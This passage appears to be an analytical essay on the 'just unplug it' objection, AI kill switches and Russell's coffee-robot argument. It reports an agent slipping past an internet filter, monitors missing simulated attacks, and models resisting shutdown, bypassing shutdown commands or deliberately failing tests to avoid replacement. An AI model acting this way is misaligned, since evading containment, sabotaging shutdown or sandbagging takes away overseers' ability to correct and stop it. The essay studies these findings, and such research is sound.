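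Each extra safeguard multiplies the protection against a machine that has no reason to resist being switched off. But the coffee robot has an incentive to resist, and if it is also capable enough, the safeguards may all fail for that same reason.

### Emergency stops inside companies

President Trump is more optimistic, saying of robots that people will "always have something to stop them", which he described as "a little gear". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, quotes the remark but reports that no red button for AI exists. A company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs on many of them. Companies are therefore building layers of software to detect suspicious behavior, halt agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and withdraw the resources they use. One product, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets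 an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that the agents need.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 accidentally tested such arrangements. An agent in a training run sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap it had found in the filter meant to keep it off the internet. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives much the same account, and neither report attributes the delay to the agent.

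The company noticed the problem quickly and had the means to stop the run, but stopping it still took most of an afternoon. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a rule that staff should pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the September alert fell under that rule, the run continued for about five times as long as it should have.

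*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes LeCun as writing that an AI takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes". In September, competent engineers found that an automatic stop OpenAI had installed didn't work when they needed it, though nothing like a takeover happened.

By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company could halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system, which tracks the company's research jobs and can stop any of them. A job must request permission each time it uses the model, and once someone has marked the job for stopping, its next request fails. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a temporary store of earlier permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. The system covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced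 models. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down models that serve customers.

If staff had been able to give that order when they acknowledged the September alert, the agent would have been online for less than 16 minutes instead of about two hours and 40 minutes. If they had first used the full 30 minutes to check for a false alarm, the agent would have been online for about 43 minutes. Almost all of the remaining time is spent noticing and deciding, which a faster switch can't shorten. OpenAI told Axios that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the time for deciding but would also stop some jobs for no good reason.

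If Control Room breaks down, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the system also refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. If the coffee robot had a switch like this, leaving it alone would still be worth 0.9 cups, but breaking it would stop the robot and leave the customer with nothing, so the robot would have a reason to keep the switch working. It would still do better if nobody ever gave the order to stop. The design therefore protects the switch well but does less to protect the decisions that people and monitoring programs make about when to use it.

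Those monitoring programs are far from perfect. Anthropic tested its own on 40 simulated attacks, checking each one ten times. Axios links this work to a risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If each check had an independent 50 percent chance of success, an attack would escape all ten only about once in a thousand cases, so the 20 consistent misses point to blind spots that repeated checks don't remove. METR, a research nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the same system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

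The failures aren't a reason to give up on monitoring. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before several of the company's own models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI made that judgment in hindsight, but a day would have been ample time to use almost any off-switch. But OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it watches.

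### Whether people would press it

*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* argues that people probably wouldn't press the off-switch even if it worked. Its example is OpenAI, whose board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days. The board had the authority to dismiss him, but it couldn't make the decision last because employees and investors had too much to lose. Many people would also have something to lose if a widely used AI system were shut down, and they would object even if the system did nothing to defend itself.

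The owner's choice has the same form as the robot's. Suppose an alarm about a café robot is correct with probability t, a misbehaving robot would do $10,000 of damage, and stopping it costs the café C dollars. Stopping it is worthwhile if t × 10,000 is greater than C. While the café still has baristas, an afternoon without the robot costs $300, so the owner should act on any alarm with more than a 3 percent chance of being right. After she lets the baristas go, an afternoon without the robot costs $2,000, and the threshold rises to 20 percent. The robot is no less dangerous, but a reasonable owner now ignores most of the warnings she would once have acted on. If the damage falls on her customers rather than her, she may ignore nearly all of them.

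Companies' actions in 2026 have been more encouraging than this suggests. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It admitted "great cost and delays" to its research. After the September incident it stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and abandoned further training of the model involved. The company made these expensive decisions within weeks of each other, but they mostly affected its own researchers, and customers could go on using the products they already had.

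On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which customers were using (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. Nobody had to find a data center or cut off its electricity, because Anthropic controlled the models and was willing to comply under legal pressure.

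This is the best recent evidence for the unplug objection, and it fits with the Brown findings better than it first seems to. Colgan and colleagues are concerned with cases in which the responsible company can't or won't act, and in June the company acted. The models' return 19 days later also shows that withdrawing a model needn't destroy it. People will find it easier to stop a system if they can restart it after a false alarm. We learn little from the episode about a machine that resists, or about one that other people have copies of.

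Politicians have meanwhile been arguing over who should hold what they call a kill switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system to slow down or shut down. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September, would leave the switch with the companies. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, also describes deadlines of seven days to report an incident to a federal department and 48 hours for the department to tell Congress about the worst ones. These deadlines can help people learn from an incident, but an agent like the one in September would have finished long before anyone had to report it.

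Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. An executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed on 18 September partly avoids this criticism by directing state officials to check regularly that a kill switch for the most advanced models works. That may be the order's most useful provision, given what happened at OpenAI two days later.

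The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the Lieu and Moran bill. The fear in its title isn't absurd, because anyone who gained control of a switch for systems that hospitals rely on could do great harm. But this is a better argument for guarding the switch than for having none.

### Which versions of the objection survive

"Just unplug it" largely holds as an objection for a model that one company runs on its own computers. The company can take the model offline, the government can force it to, and both have happened. The objection holds even if the model has the coffee robot's reason to resist shutdown, as long as it is unlikely to succeed. The weak points are human and mechanical, such as an alarm that nobody acts on or an automatic stop that fails. People can't be counted on to halt such a system instantly, since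 the September run continued for hours after the alert.

The "just unplug it" objection is weaker when other firms run the same model under license, and weaker still when anyone can download it. Each operator can switch off only its own copy, so a government that wanted to shut down every copy would have to find all the operators and persuade or compel each one. This difficulty arises even if no machine has tried to avoid shutdown.

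"We can always switch it off" is not a reliable general assurance for much more capable systems. It assumes that people know where the system is, control the machines it runs on, can see what it does and can manage without it. They can lose any of these through ordinary commercial decisions. The coffee story illustrates why the machine may also have a reason to undermine all four, though Russell's foresight premise doesn't prove that it would succeed.

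A conditional version of "just unplug it" is still defensible: people can keep the ability to stop capable systems if they build off-switches early, test them, and avoid becoming so dependent on a system that they can't turn it off. This may not hold against a machine that actively resists being stopped. Axios notes that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them, and neither the June withdrawal nor the September incident tested this.

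## Why the example is heard as a survival instinct

Many people who hear the coffee story picture a robot that doesn't want to die. Russell's argument doesn't need such a robot. But an owner who finds tape over the robot's off-switch can't tell from the tape why the robot put it there. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The robot has a survival instinct, so it would try to go on existing even if nobody wanted coffee.
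- Its self-preservation is instrumental. It covered the switch because a shutdown would keep the coffee from arriving.
- It is imitating. It learned from human writing how people and fictional machines behave when someone threatens them, and it does the same.
- It is just persisting at its task. It may have learned to tape down anything that could snag on a door, for example, without taking shutdown into account at all.

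### Three tests for the robot

These explanations lead to different predictions when circumstances change. For example, the coffee might already be on the table, or an equally good robot might be ready to finish the errand. Or the robot might draw its power from the kitchen's only outlet, so the coffee machine can't brew until someone unplugs the robot.

| Why the robot resists | Coffee already delivered | Equally good robot will finish | Coffee machine needs the robot's outlet |
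|---|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | Still resists | Still resists | Resists, unless coffee matters more to it than staying on |
| Instrumental self-preservation | Stops resisting | Stops resisting | Unplugs itself |
| Imitation | Depends on which stories the scene resembles | May protest at the replacement, as characters often do | May plead or may sacrifice itself, since characters do both |
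| Persistence at the task | Starts its next task or stands idle | Carries on with the errand anyway | Keeps pressing the button on a machine with no power |

A robot that merely persists may push past a hand reaching for its switch, as a wind-up toy keeps walking into a wall, but it has no reason to prepare before the hand appears. The easiest way to detect imitation is to change the wording. If the robot resists when its owner says she will "kill" it, but not when she says she will turn it off for the night, it isn't protecting the coffee, because the coffee would be equally late in both cases.

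A robot could have both a survival instinct and an instrumental reason to stay on. In the earlier calculation, blocking the switch was worth p(1 − q) cups, where p is the risk of shutdown and q is the chance that a replacement brings the coffee. If the robot also values staying on as much as k cups, blocking is worth p(1 − q + k). With p at 0.1, k at 0.5 and no replacement, that is 0.15 cups during the errand. It falls to 0.05 after delivery, or when a replacement is certain to succeed, while a robot without the instinct would gain nothing by blocking in either case. The outlet test would not detect this weak instinct, because the robot values a cup of coffee more than staying on and so unplugs itself.

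Some goals make the tests harder to apply. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) defines an agent with survival as its final goal as one that maximizes the expected number of steps for which it exists, with later steps counting for less. An agent with only an instrumental interest in survival maximizes some other reward, discounted in the same way. For a robot that brings one cup every morning while it is running, the two totals are identical. It never reaches a final delivery, so the first test can't be run, and its ordinary behavior doesn't show which total it is maximizing. Altman concludes that observing behavior from outside can't reliably distinguish the two kinds of agent. Giving the daily robot an equally good colleague would help, though, because only the survival total would still depend on this robot.

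The evidence from language models is similarly hard to interpret. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents run by language models had to find energy and could share it or reproduce. Nobody gave them survival as an objective, but every model behaved in recognizably survival-oriented ways. The paper attributes this to training text, since people who write about decisions also write down evolved habits of reasoning. This is plausible, but a world built around finding energy also strongly suggests what its inhabitants should do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes from two other studies that the evidence can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by the scenario's design.

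### Words that belong to living things

Russell's slogan describes a switched-off robot as "dead", although it can be switched back on, whereas death is permanent and nearly everyone wants to avoid it. The "you" in the slogan also puts listeners in the robot's place, and they attribute their own fear of dying to it. In his 2020 slides, Russell has the robot say, "I can't fetch the coffee if I'm dead". The robot in the TED talk says it will do anything "to defend myself", a phrase people normally use about their bodies or their rights.

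In a World Economic Forum interview transcribed in GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, Russell explained how asking a person for coffee differs from giving a machine that objective. The person knows that getting coffee isn't supposed to become their "life's mission", to be pursued even if they have to "kill everybody else" in Starbucks. The killing is the most vivid part of the example, although Russell's point is about the unspoken limits on a request.

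Russell knows that the example can be heard as describing a survival instinct. In a 2019 article for IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would prevent a shutdown because it would otherwise fail at its objective, not because it "wants to stay alive". LeCun had said that AIs would have no self-preservation instincts, jealousy or other destructive "emotions" unless people built them in. Later in the same article, Russell replied that the machine is "going to have those emotions anyway, as subgoals" of any objective.

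Russell was borrowing the word "emotion" from LeCun, and he goes on to say that death isn't bad in itself for a machine. Still, a subgoal isn't an emotion. A person who takes an umbrella to work has the subgoal of staying dry and may feel nothing about rain. Russell's reply also covers only part of LeCun's list. Staying switched on helps a robot deliver coffee, but it is hard to see how jealousy would. Russell's own list omits jealousy and adds acquiring resources and discovering knowledge, which are much easier to defend as subgoals.

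The TED talk has a less obvious slip. When Russell introduced his redesigned robot, which pursues only what people want, he said that it has "no interest in preserving its existence whatsoever", unlike the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, whose laws require them to protect themselves. A listener could reasonably infer that the coffee robot does. But neither robot has survival as a goal in itself, and both would step out of the way of a truck, because a robot that has been run over can't do its job. Russell's redesign removes the robot's reason to stop its owner from switching it off.

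Russell also drew a comparison with HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He attributed the film's conflict to HAL's mission, which makes its self-preservation instrumental. LeCun and Zador describe the same plot as a computer turning on the crew "in an act of self-preservation". The philosopher Maarten Boudry begins *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026) with the scene in which an astronaut removes HAL's memory modules one by one while HAL pleads and says, "I'm afraid, Dave." Boudry allows that HAL may only be performing its fear. Pleading could also be a tactic for saving the mission. But this is the scene people remember, so HAL is a poor choice for showing that a machine can resist shutdown without fear.

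### No evolution, no instinct

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the 2019 Scientific American article that prompted the Facebook exchange with Russell, LeCun and Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. In their view, intelligence helps an animal survive, as horns do, but doesn't create that drive. An animal's goals are instincts that natural selection built into its nervous system. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they "did not need to evolve a survival instinct".

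LeCun and Zador compared species to argue that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight.

The animal evidence is a good reason not to assume that an intelligent machine will want to rule. It is less relevant to the coffee robot, which doesn't seek rank over anyone. LeCun and Zador also wrote that, in AI, intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". Russell agrees and uses this as a premise of his argument, but LeCun and Zador don't discuss in their article what follows from a goal like fetching coffee when somebody reaches for the switch.

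The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a related charge four years earlier. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that stories about AI disasters project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He found it telling that few prophets of technology imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate. He also asked why an intelligent system would deliberately disable its safeguards, writing, "Why would it want to?" The coffee robot, which appeared in print the following year, answers that question with an example of a machine that would do so in order to deliver the coffee.

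In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker compared the fear of a robot takeover to worrying that jet planes, which fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize cattle. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", he wrote. He suggested that a designed machine could as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. A machine like a shmoo would pass the outlet test, but it might still resist someone who tried to stop it from barbecuing itself.

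Pinker disputed the instrumental argument in a conversation with Russell, recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). He called it fallacious to argue that because a system can't achieve a goal if it doesn't exist, it must maximize its own survival "at all costs." He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because its programming serves the colony rather than the bee.

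The iPhone doesn't test the argument, because it has no plan that depends on staying dry. The bee is a better example, but it fits the instrumental account. Its death serves the goal, just as shutting down serves the robot's goal when the coffee machine needs the outlet. The bee also complicates LeCun and Zador's story, because natural selection produced an animal that doesn't put its own survival first. Russell's argument doesn't require self-protection "at all costs" either, since his robot has a reason to protect itself only as far as that helps with the coffee.

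Russell replied that he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who believed the problem was a will to dominance, and called that version of the argument a straw man. He said the problem comes from the machine's objective. It remains even if the machine has many goals, because together they still rank possible futures and are likely to leave out something people care about. This is a fair answer to the charge of projection, but it doesn't show that real machines rank futures this way, and Pinker continued to doubt that engineers would put such a system in charge of anything.

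The subtitle of the *Terminator* article says that AI never needed to evolve and so didn't develop a survival instinct. Alexander Turner, whose theorems about shutdown came up earlier, pointed out online as TurnTrout that even if evolution produces survival instincts, other processes might too. An engineer could build a survival instinct on purpose, and training could produce one by accident. Turner's point shows only that the subtitle's argument doesn't rule out a survival instinct in AI. He also granted that the article raises a good question about why the objectives people choose would have to reward seeking power.

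Boudry defends a more careful version of the evolutionary argument, based on a paper he wrote with Simon Friedrich. He argues that AI systems won't develop instincts for self-preservation unless people let them evolve through blind natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition between AI developers already amounts to such a process. Boudry thinks this competition is closer to domesticating animals, because people decide which systems to copy and favor friendly and obedient ones.

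Domestication doesn't remove a survival instinct, however. Cattle have been under human control for thousands of years and still run from danger. Boudry could reply that cattle inherited their fear from wild ancestors, which AI systems don't have. But language models learned from text written by people, who do fear death, so they could pick up self-protective behavior by imitation without necessarily acquiring the fear.

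Another version of the essay appears as Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*. Its summary extends the charge to instrumental convergence itself, saying that the idea relies too much on an analogy with evolved organisms. The argument doesn't rely on that analogy, though people may hear it that way. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, protects itself because it can't play chess when it is off. The summary is more persuasive when it says that well-designed AI systems have conditional goals that people control from outside. Such a machine has no fixed objective, so Russell's argument doesn't apply to it.

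### Two opposite misreadings

Some people conclude from the coffee story that the machine is afraid to die. Others know that machines aren't afraid of anything, so they conclude that the argument must be wrong. Both groups assume that only something that cares about its own life would resist being shut down.

People can easily reach the first misreading from a correct premise. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realize that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. This is Russell's argument without his condition about a fixed objective. But Hinton has also said of chatbots that "They want to survive like we do". People want to survive even when they have no task left to finish, and the argument about subgoals doesn't imply that a machine would.

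The Quanta essay is closer to the second misreading. It draws on the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks a machine could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, with parts that depend on one another and would fall apart without constant upkeep. Such a machine would care more about existing than about its owner's goals. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, because it might refuse a trip to Mars by saying, "That's too risky for me. You go." The essay concludes from this that Hinton's argument fails, since self-preservation would have to be the core goal and not a subgoal.

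The coffee robot doesn't need to care about existing to compare a plan in which it arrives with one in which it doesn't, though Di Paolo may well be right about what it takes to care. His Mars robot is useful mainly as a contrast. A robot with a strong survival instinct might refuse to cross a busy road for coffee, but Russell's robot would cross if that gave it the best chance of delivering the cup, even if it was certain to break down for good a minute later.

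In the same essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects that a person sent for coffee doesn't do everything possible to avoid being stopped. She is challenging the assumption that an intelligent agent pursues one goal above everything else. This is a much better objection than saying that machines have no feelings. Mitchell adds that nobody worries about Sora, a video generator, trying to avoid a shutdown, and that people see a self-preservation instinct in chatbots because chatbots use language so well. Russell's robot also uses language, speaking in the first person.

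### When it makes sense to say that a robot wants something

People can say the coffee robot "wants" something without implying that it has feelings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the word a more modest use in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he asked how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. The player could work through the computer's program (the design stance) or trace what happens in its circuits (the physical stance). The best chess computers were already too complicated for either method, so the player would do better to ask what move would be most rational for an opponent with the computer's information and the goal of winning. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

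When a chess player says that a program wants to protect its king, they are predicting that it will castle early and block a check, without implying that it feels anxious. The program protects its king because losing it means losing the game. In a variant of chess where players win by losing all their pieces, including the king, a good program would give up its king as readily as a pawn. The coffee robot stays on for roughly the same reason that the program protects its king in ordinary chess, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

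Dennett wrote that calling a chess program's goals desires or "Intentional whatnots" makes no difference to the prediction. He also considered creatures on a distant planet that had been shaped by natural selection. An observer could work out their goals from what they need to survive, and couldn't suppose that they "normally desire their own destruction". He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", since it assumes only that the creatures perceive, act and are rational. An observer using this method starts from survival for evolved creatures, but from the rules of the game for a chess computer. A listener who starts from survival when thinking about the coffee robot will imagine that it fears being switched off. Starting from its task leads instead to Russell's argument that it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

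Saying that the robot wants to deliver coffee is legitimate if it predicts what the robot does, including when the details change. If the robot protects itself only as a means to delivering coffee, this description correctly predicts its behavior in all three test cases above, whereas saying that it is afraid to die gives the wrong prediction each time.

Dennett warned that the intentional stance's predictions fail when a system is badly designed, and the philosopher Stephen Stich criticized his reliance on "idealized rationality". The prediction that the coffee robot will disable its switch assumes that it plans well enough to think of doing so. A robot that often makes simple mistakes, such as forgetting the milk, may not plan that well. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post about AI safety, recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a given system as an agent, instead of arguing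 over whether it is one. For the coffee robot, the answer could be different when predicting how it will find the café than when predicting whether it will foresee a shutdown.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the intentional stance reveals anything about a machine's real nature. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the machine is really like. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) holds that, by Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is at least good evidence that it really is an intentional agent. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further and concludes that, on many accounts of belief and desire, agents built around language models can have both. Russell's argument doesn't depend on who is right, but the dispute is a reason to be wary both of flat denials that machines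 can want things and of taking a chatbot's pleas at face value.

### Removing an instinct or changing an objective

Each explanation calls for a different fix. If the robot has a survival instinct, designers should find out where it came from and remove it. If its self-preservation is instrumental, there is nothing separate to remove, because an engineer could delete "stay switched on" from the robot's subgoals and the robot would derive it again the next time it planned to fetch coffee. The engineer has to change the objective or the circumstances, perhaps by making the robot unsure what its owner wants or by providing a good replacement for the robot. If the behavior is imitated, the training examples need to change. If the robot is only persisting with its task, a clear rule about when to stop may be enough.

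Blocking the switch is worth 0.15 cups to the robot that values staying on at half a cup of coffee. Removing its survival instinct lowers that value to 0.1 cups, while providing a perfect replacement instead lowers it to 0.05. Both changes are needed to bring it to zero. LeCun's advice not to build in an instinct is therefore sound, but following it leaves two thirds of this robot's incentive to block the switch.

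Language models that resist shutdown or replacement may cite their task or their own fate, and in tests these two kinds of resistance responded to different changes. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models decisions about themselves, such as whether to shut down or hand their work to a replacement. When agents faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion, resistance citing their own fate fell from 10 percent of episodes to 3 percent, while resistance citing the task stayed at 12 percent. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, resistance citing the task fell by about half, and resistance citing the agent's own fate didn't change. The paper suggests restricting agents instead of deleting them to address resistance based on their own fate, and setting clear priorities with a working fallback to address resistance based on the task.

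An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, so Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the agent itself stood to lose anything. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 percent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, but in only 5 percent when the score had no such consequence. But they resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool as when it would remove them (64 percent against 51 percent). Much of the apparent self-protection may therefore be an attempt to protect the work. When the agent's own fate was at stake, its behavior could still reflect either a survival instinct or an imitation of one, and these comparisons can't distinguish between the two.

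### The errand without death or fear

The coffee story doesn't need any of the words that cause the trouble. It could go like this:

A robot has to bring its owner a cup of coffee from the café. Its software compares plans by how likely each one is to get the cup to the owner's desk. Someone might switch the robot off on the way, and nobody else might bring the coffee. Covering the switch first makes that less likely, so plans that begin this way score slightly higher, and the robot covers its switch for the same reason a satnav avoids a closed road. Once the cup is on the desk, covering the switch no longer improves any plan, and the owner can turn the robot off.

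In this version, a listener can see the assumptions that the robot compares plans, that nobody else will bring the coffee and that nothing else counts in the score, and can ask whether a real machine is like that. It also covers what happens after delivery, which the slogan leaves out. LeCun's point about instincts no longer looks like an objection, because the story doesn't include any.

"A robot that is off can't fetch the coffee" is accurate, but it loses the joke and probably most of the audience, and it sounds too obvious to be worth repeating. Comparing the robot to a satnav may also be too reassuring. A satnav chooses among roads already on its map, while a capable robot might protect its errand in a way nobody had listed, such as locking the café door. Talking about what the robot wants conveys this better than talking about scores, because listeners are used to people finding unexpected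 ways to get what they want.

A speaker who wants to keep Russell's line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," could add "but once you've delivered it, being dead is no problem." The joke would still work, and no listener would think it describes a person.

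## Shutdown tests on language models and how they were reported

Since 2025, researchers have put language models in situations much like the coffee errand, where the model has a job to do, a shutdown is coming, and the model can prevent it. These tests measure shutdown resistance, meaning any behavior that prevents or delays a shutdown, whatever its cause. They can show that a model acts like the coffee robot, but it is harder to show that it does so for the robot's reason, because the same behavior can come from a survival instinct, a plan to finish the job, imitation of human characters, or a habit of continuing to work.

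### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), from the nonprofit Palisade Research, reports the largest set of trials, with more than 100,000 on thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of mathematics problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would trigger a shutdown, so a model that continued as normal would not finish its task. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it bypassed the shutdown and answered further problems.

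In the maths test, the shutdown was certain and nobody had offered to finish the problems. By the calculation in the coffee example, blocking the shutdown was therefore worth as much as the whole task, and a machine whose only goal was to solve the problems would have blocked it every time.

Thorstad reports in his critique of the shutdown problem that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials when the researchers gave no instruction about allowing it. According to Ukranews' *Grok is the most stubborn. AI sabotages shutdown to complete tasks*, eight of the thirteen models resisted at least once in 1,000 attempts, so five never did.

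The researchers then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Putting it in the user's message cut resistance to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but had much less effect on Grok 4.

| Instruction to Grok 4 | Trials in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown (in the user's message) | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over every other instruction | 2% |
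| Allow the shutdown (in the system prompt) | 97% |

The 97 percent figure that many accounts of the study repeat comes from the last row. A system prompt is the text in which a developer sets out a model's role and rules before the user writes anything. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was placed there, where one would expect it to carry at least as much weight. The 97 percent figure is the worst result for one model under one placement of the instruction. It is neither typical of the thirteen models nor Grok 4's response to the most forceful wording.

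LeCun had argued that any competent designer would add safeguard terms to a machine's objective. For GPT-5 and o3, a one-sentence instruction in the user's message served much the same purpose, preventing almost all resistance to shutdown. Relying on such an instruction is risky, however, because Grok 4 resisted slightly more when it was in the system prompt, which seems the more authoritative place, than when there was no instruction at all.

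### Google DeepMind's explanation

Palisade had published early results before the full paper, and in July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They argued that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and that it was unclear which instruction took priority. They built a similar environment and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

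| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

DeepMind counted anything except immediately running the command as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the 7 percent in the first row doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93 percent of runs. Sometimes the model did nothing, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. The clearer instructions therefore also told it to keep running the command.

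The last row covers runs in which the model had already finished its task, like a robot that has already delivered the coffee. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs, so there was no resistance in any of the 2,000 runs. A model with a strong survival instinct would have resisted in at least some of them. This is the best evidence from the maths test against such an instinct, and it is what we would expect from Russell's argument.

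DeepMind introduced the prospect of wiping and replacing the model only after making the shutdown order the top priority. The result therefore shows only that a clear order outweighed whatever value these models placed on their own survival, which could have been small rather than zero. DeepMind accepts that the results leave room for a mild preference for self-preservation. According to Zhang and colleagues, Schlatter and colleagues had found that telling a model it would never run again modestly increased resistance in models that already resisted. Even this increase could be instrumental, since a model that never runs again can't come back and finish the problems.

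DeepMind's explanation is a good argument against seeing a survival instinct in the maths test, but it doesn't rebut Russell. It attributes the resistance to "a misguided attempt to complete what it perceives as the primary goal", which is very close to his explanation of the coffee robot. In the discussion below the post, a co-author distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt the task it has just been given. In the general kind, training leaves the model with a lasting tendency to preserve itself. He thought the narrow kind and ordinary instruction-following were enough to explain the results.

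A critic answered that people had been worried about the narrow kind all along, since a model could work out afresh in every task that staying on would help. The author replied that he would worry much less if a sentence could reliably make a model put obedience above the task. Russell's robot is an example of the narrow kind, so the critic is right that the experiment bears on the coffee story. But the robot's objective is fixed, so no instruction from its owner would change its behavior, whereas most of these models changed theirs when told clearly what mattered more.

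The two sides also disagreed about how unclear the original orders were. One version told models to allow the shutdown even if they had not completed the task, which seems clear enough. Another commenter compared it to telling someone taking a quiz to let go of their pen if anybody tries to take it, then finding they have hidden it. DeepMind compared the test to an escape room, where a player might take an announcement that the game is about to end as part of the puzzle. Gemini raised this possibility in its written reasoning in 89 percent of the runs where it received the advance instruction but didn't comply. If a model treats the shutdown as part of a puzzle, its behavior is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real one.

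Palisade's researchers replied that neither unclear instructions nor a wish to survive could be the whole explanation. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* quotes their preferred explanation, that some models learn during reinforcement learning to prioritize finishing tasks over carefully following instructions. The researchers had tried clearer wording themselves and still found some resistance to shutdown. When DeepMind tested Palisade's wording in its own environment, that wording worked less well than DeepMind's. In its December 2025 appeal for donations, *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade said current models "go hard" at tasks. It acknowledged that behavioral tests mostly prove that a model can do something, and provide less evidence about when or why it will.

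Palisade's explanation could describe either instrumental self-preservation or mere persistence. A model that simply kept working through its task would have shut itself down by asking for the next problem. The models that resisted acted against the shutdown before it happened, so they must have treated it as an obstacle. But they may not have weighed the consequences, since training that often rewards a model for clearing obstacles could make the same response habitual.

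### A replication and four reasons for caution

BlueDot, which runs training projects in AI safety, published a one-week replication by a participant in a December 2025 program. The participant ran Palisade's code on o4-mini with a system prompt that told the model to allow shutdown. The model resisted in about 15 percent of 100 runs. Palisade had reported 23 percent in 1,000 runs, and the difference could be due to chance. In another 100 runs, which used wording based on DeepMind's, the model never resisted.

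This confirms that both groups' findings hold for at least one model outside their laboratories. But zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The participant also changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions at the same time, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

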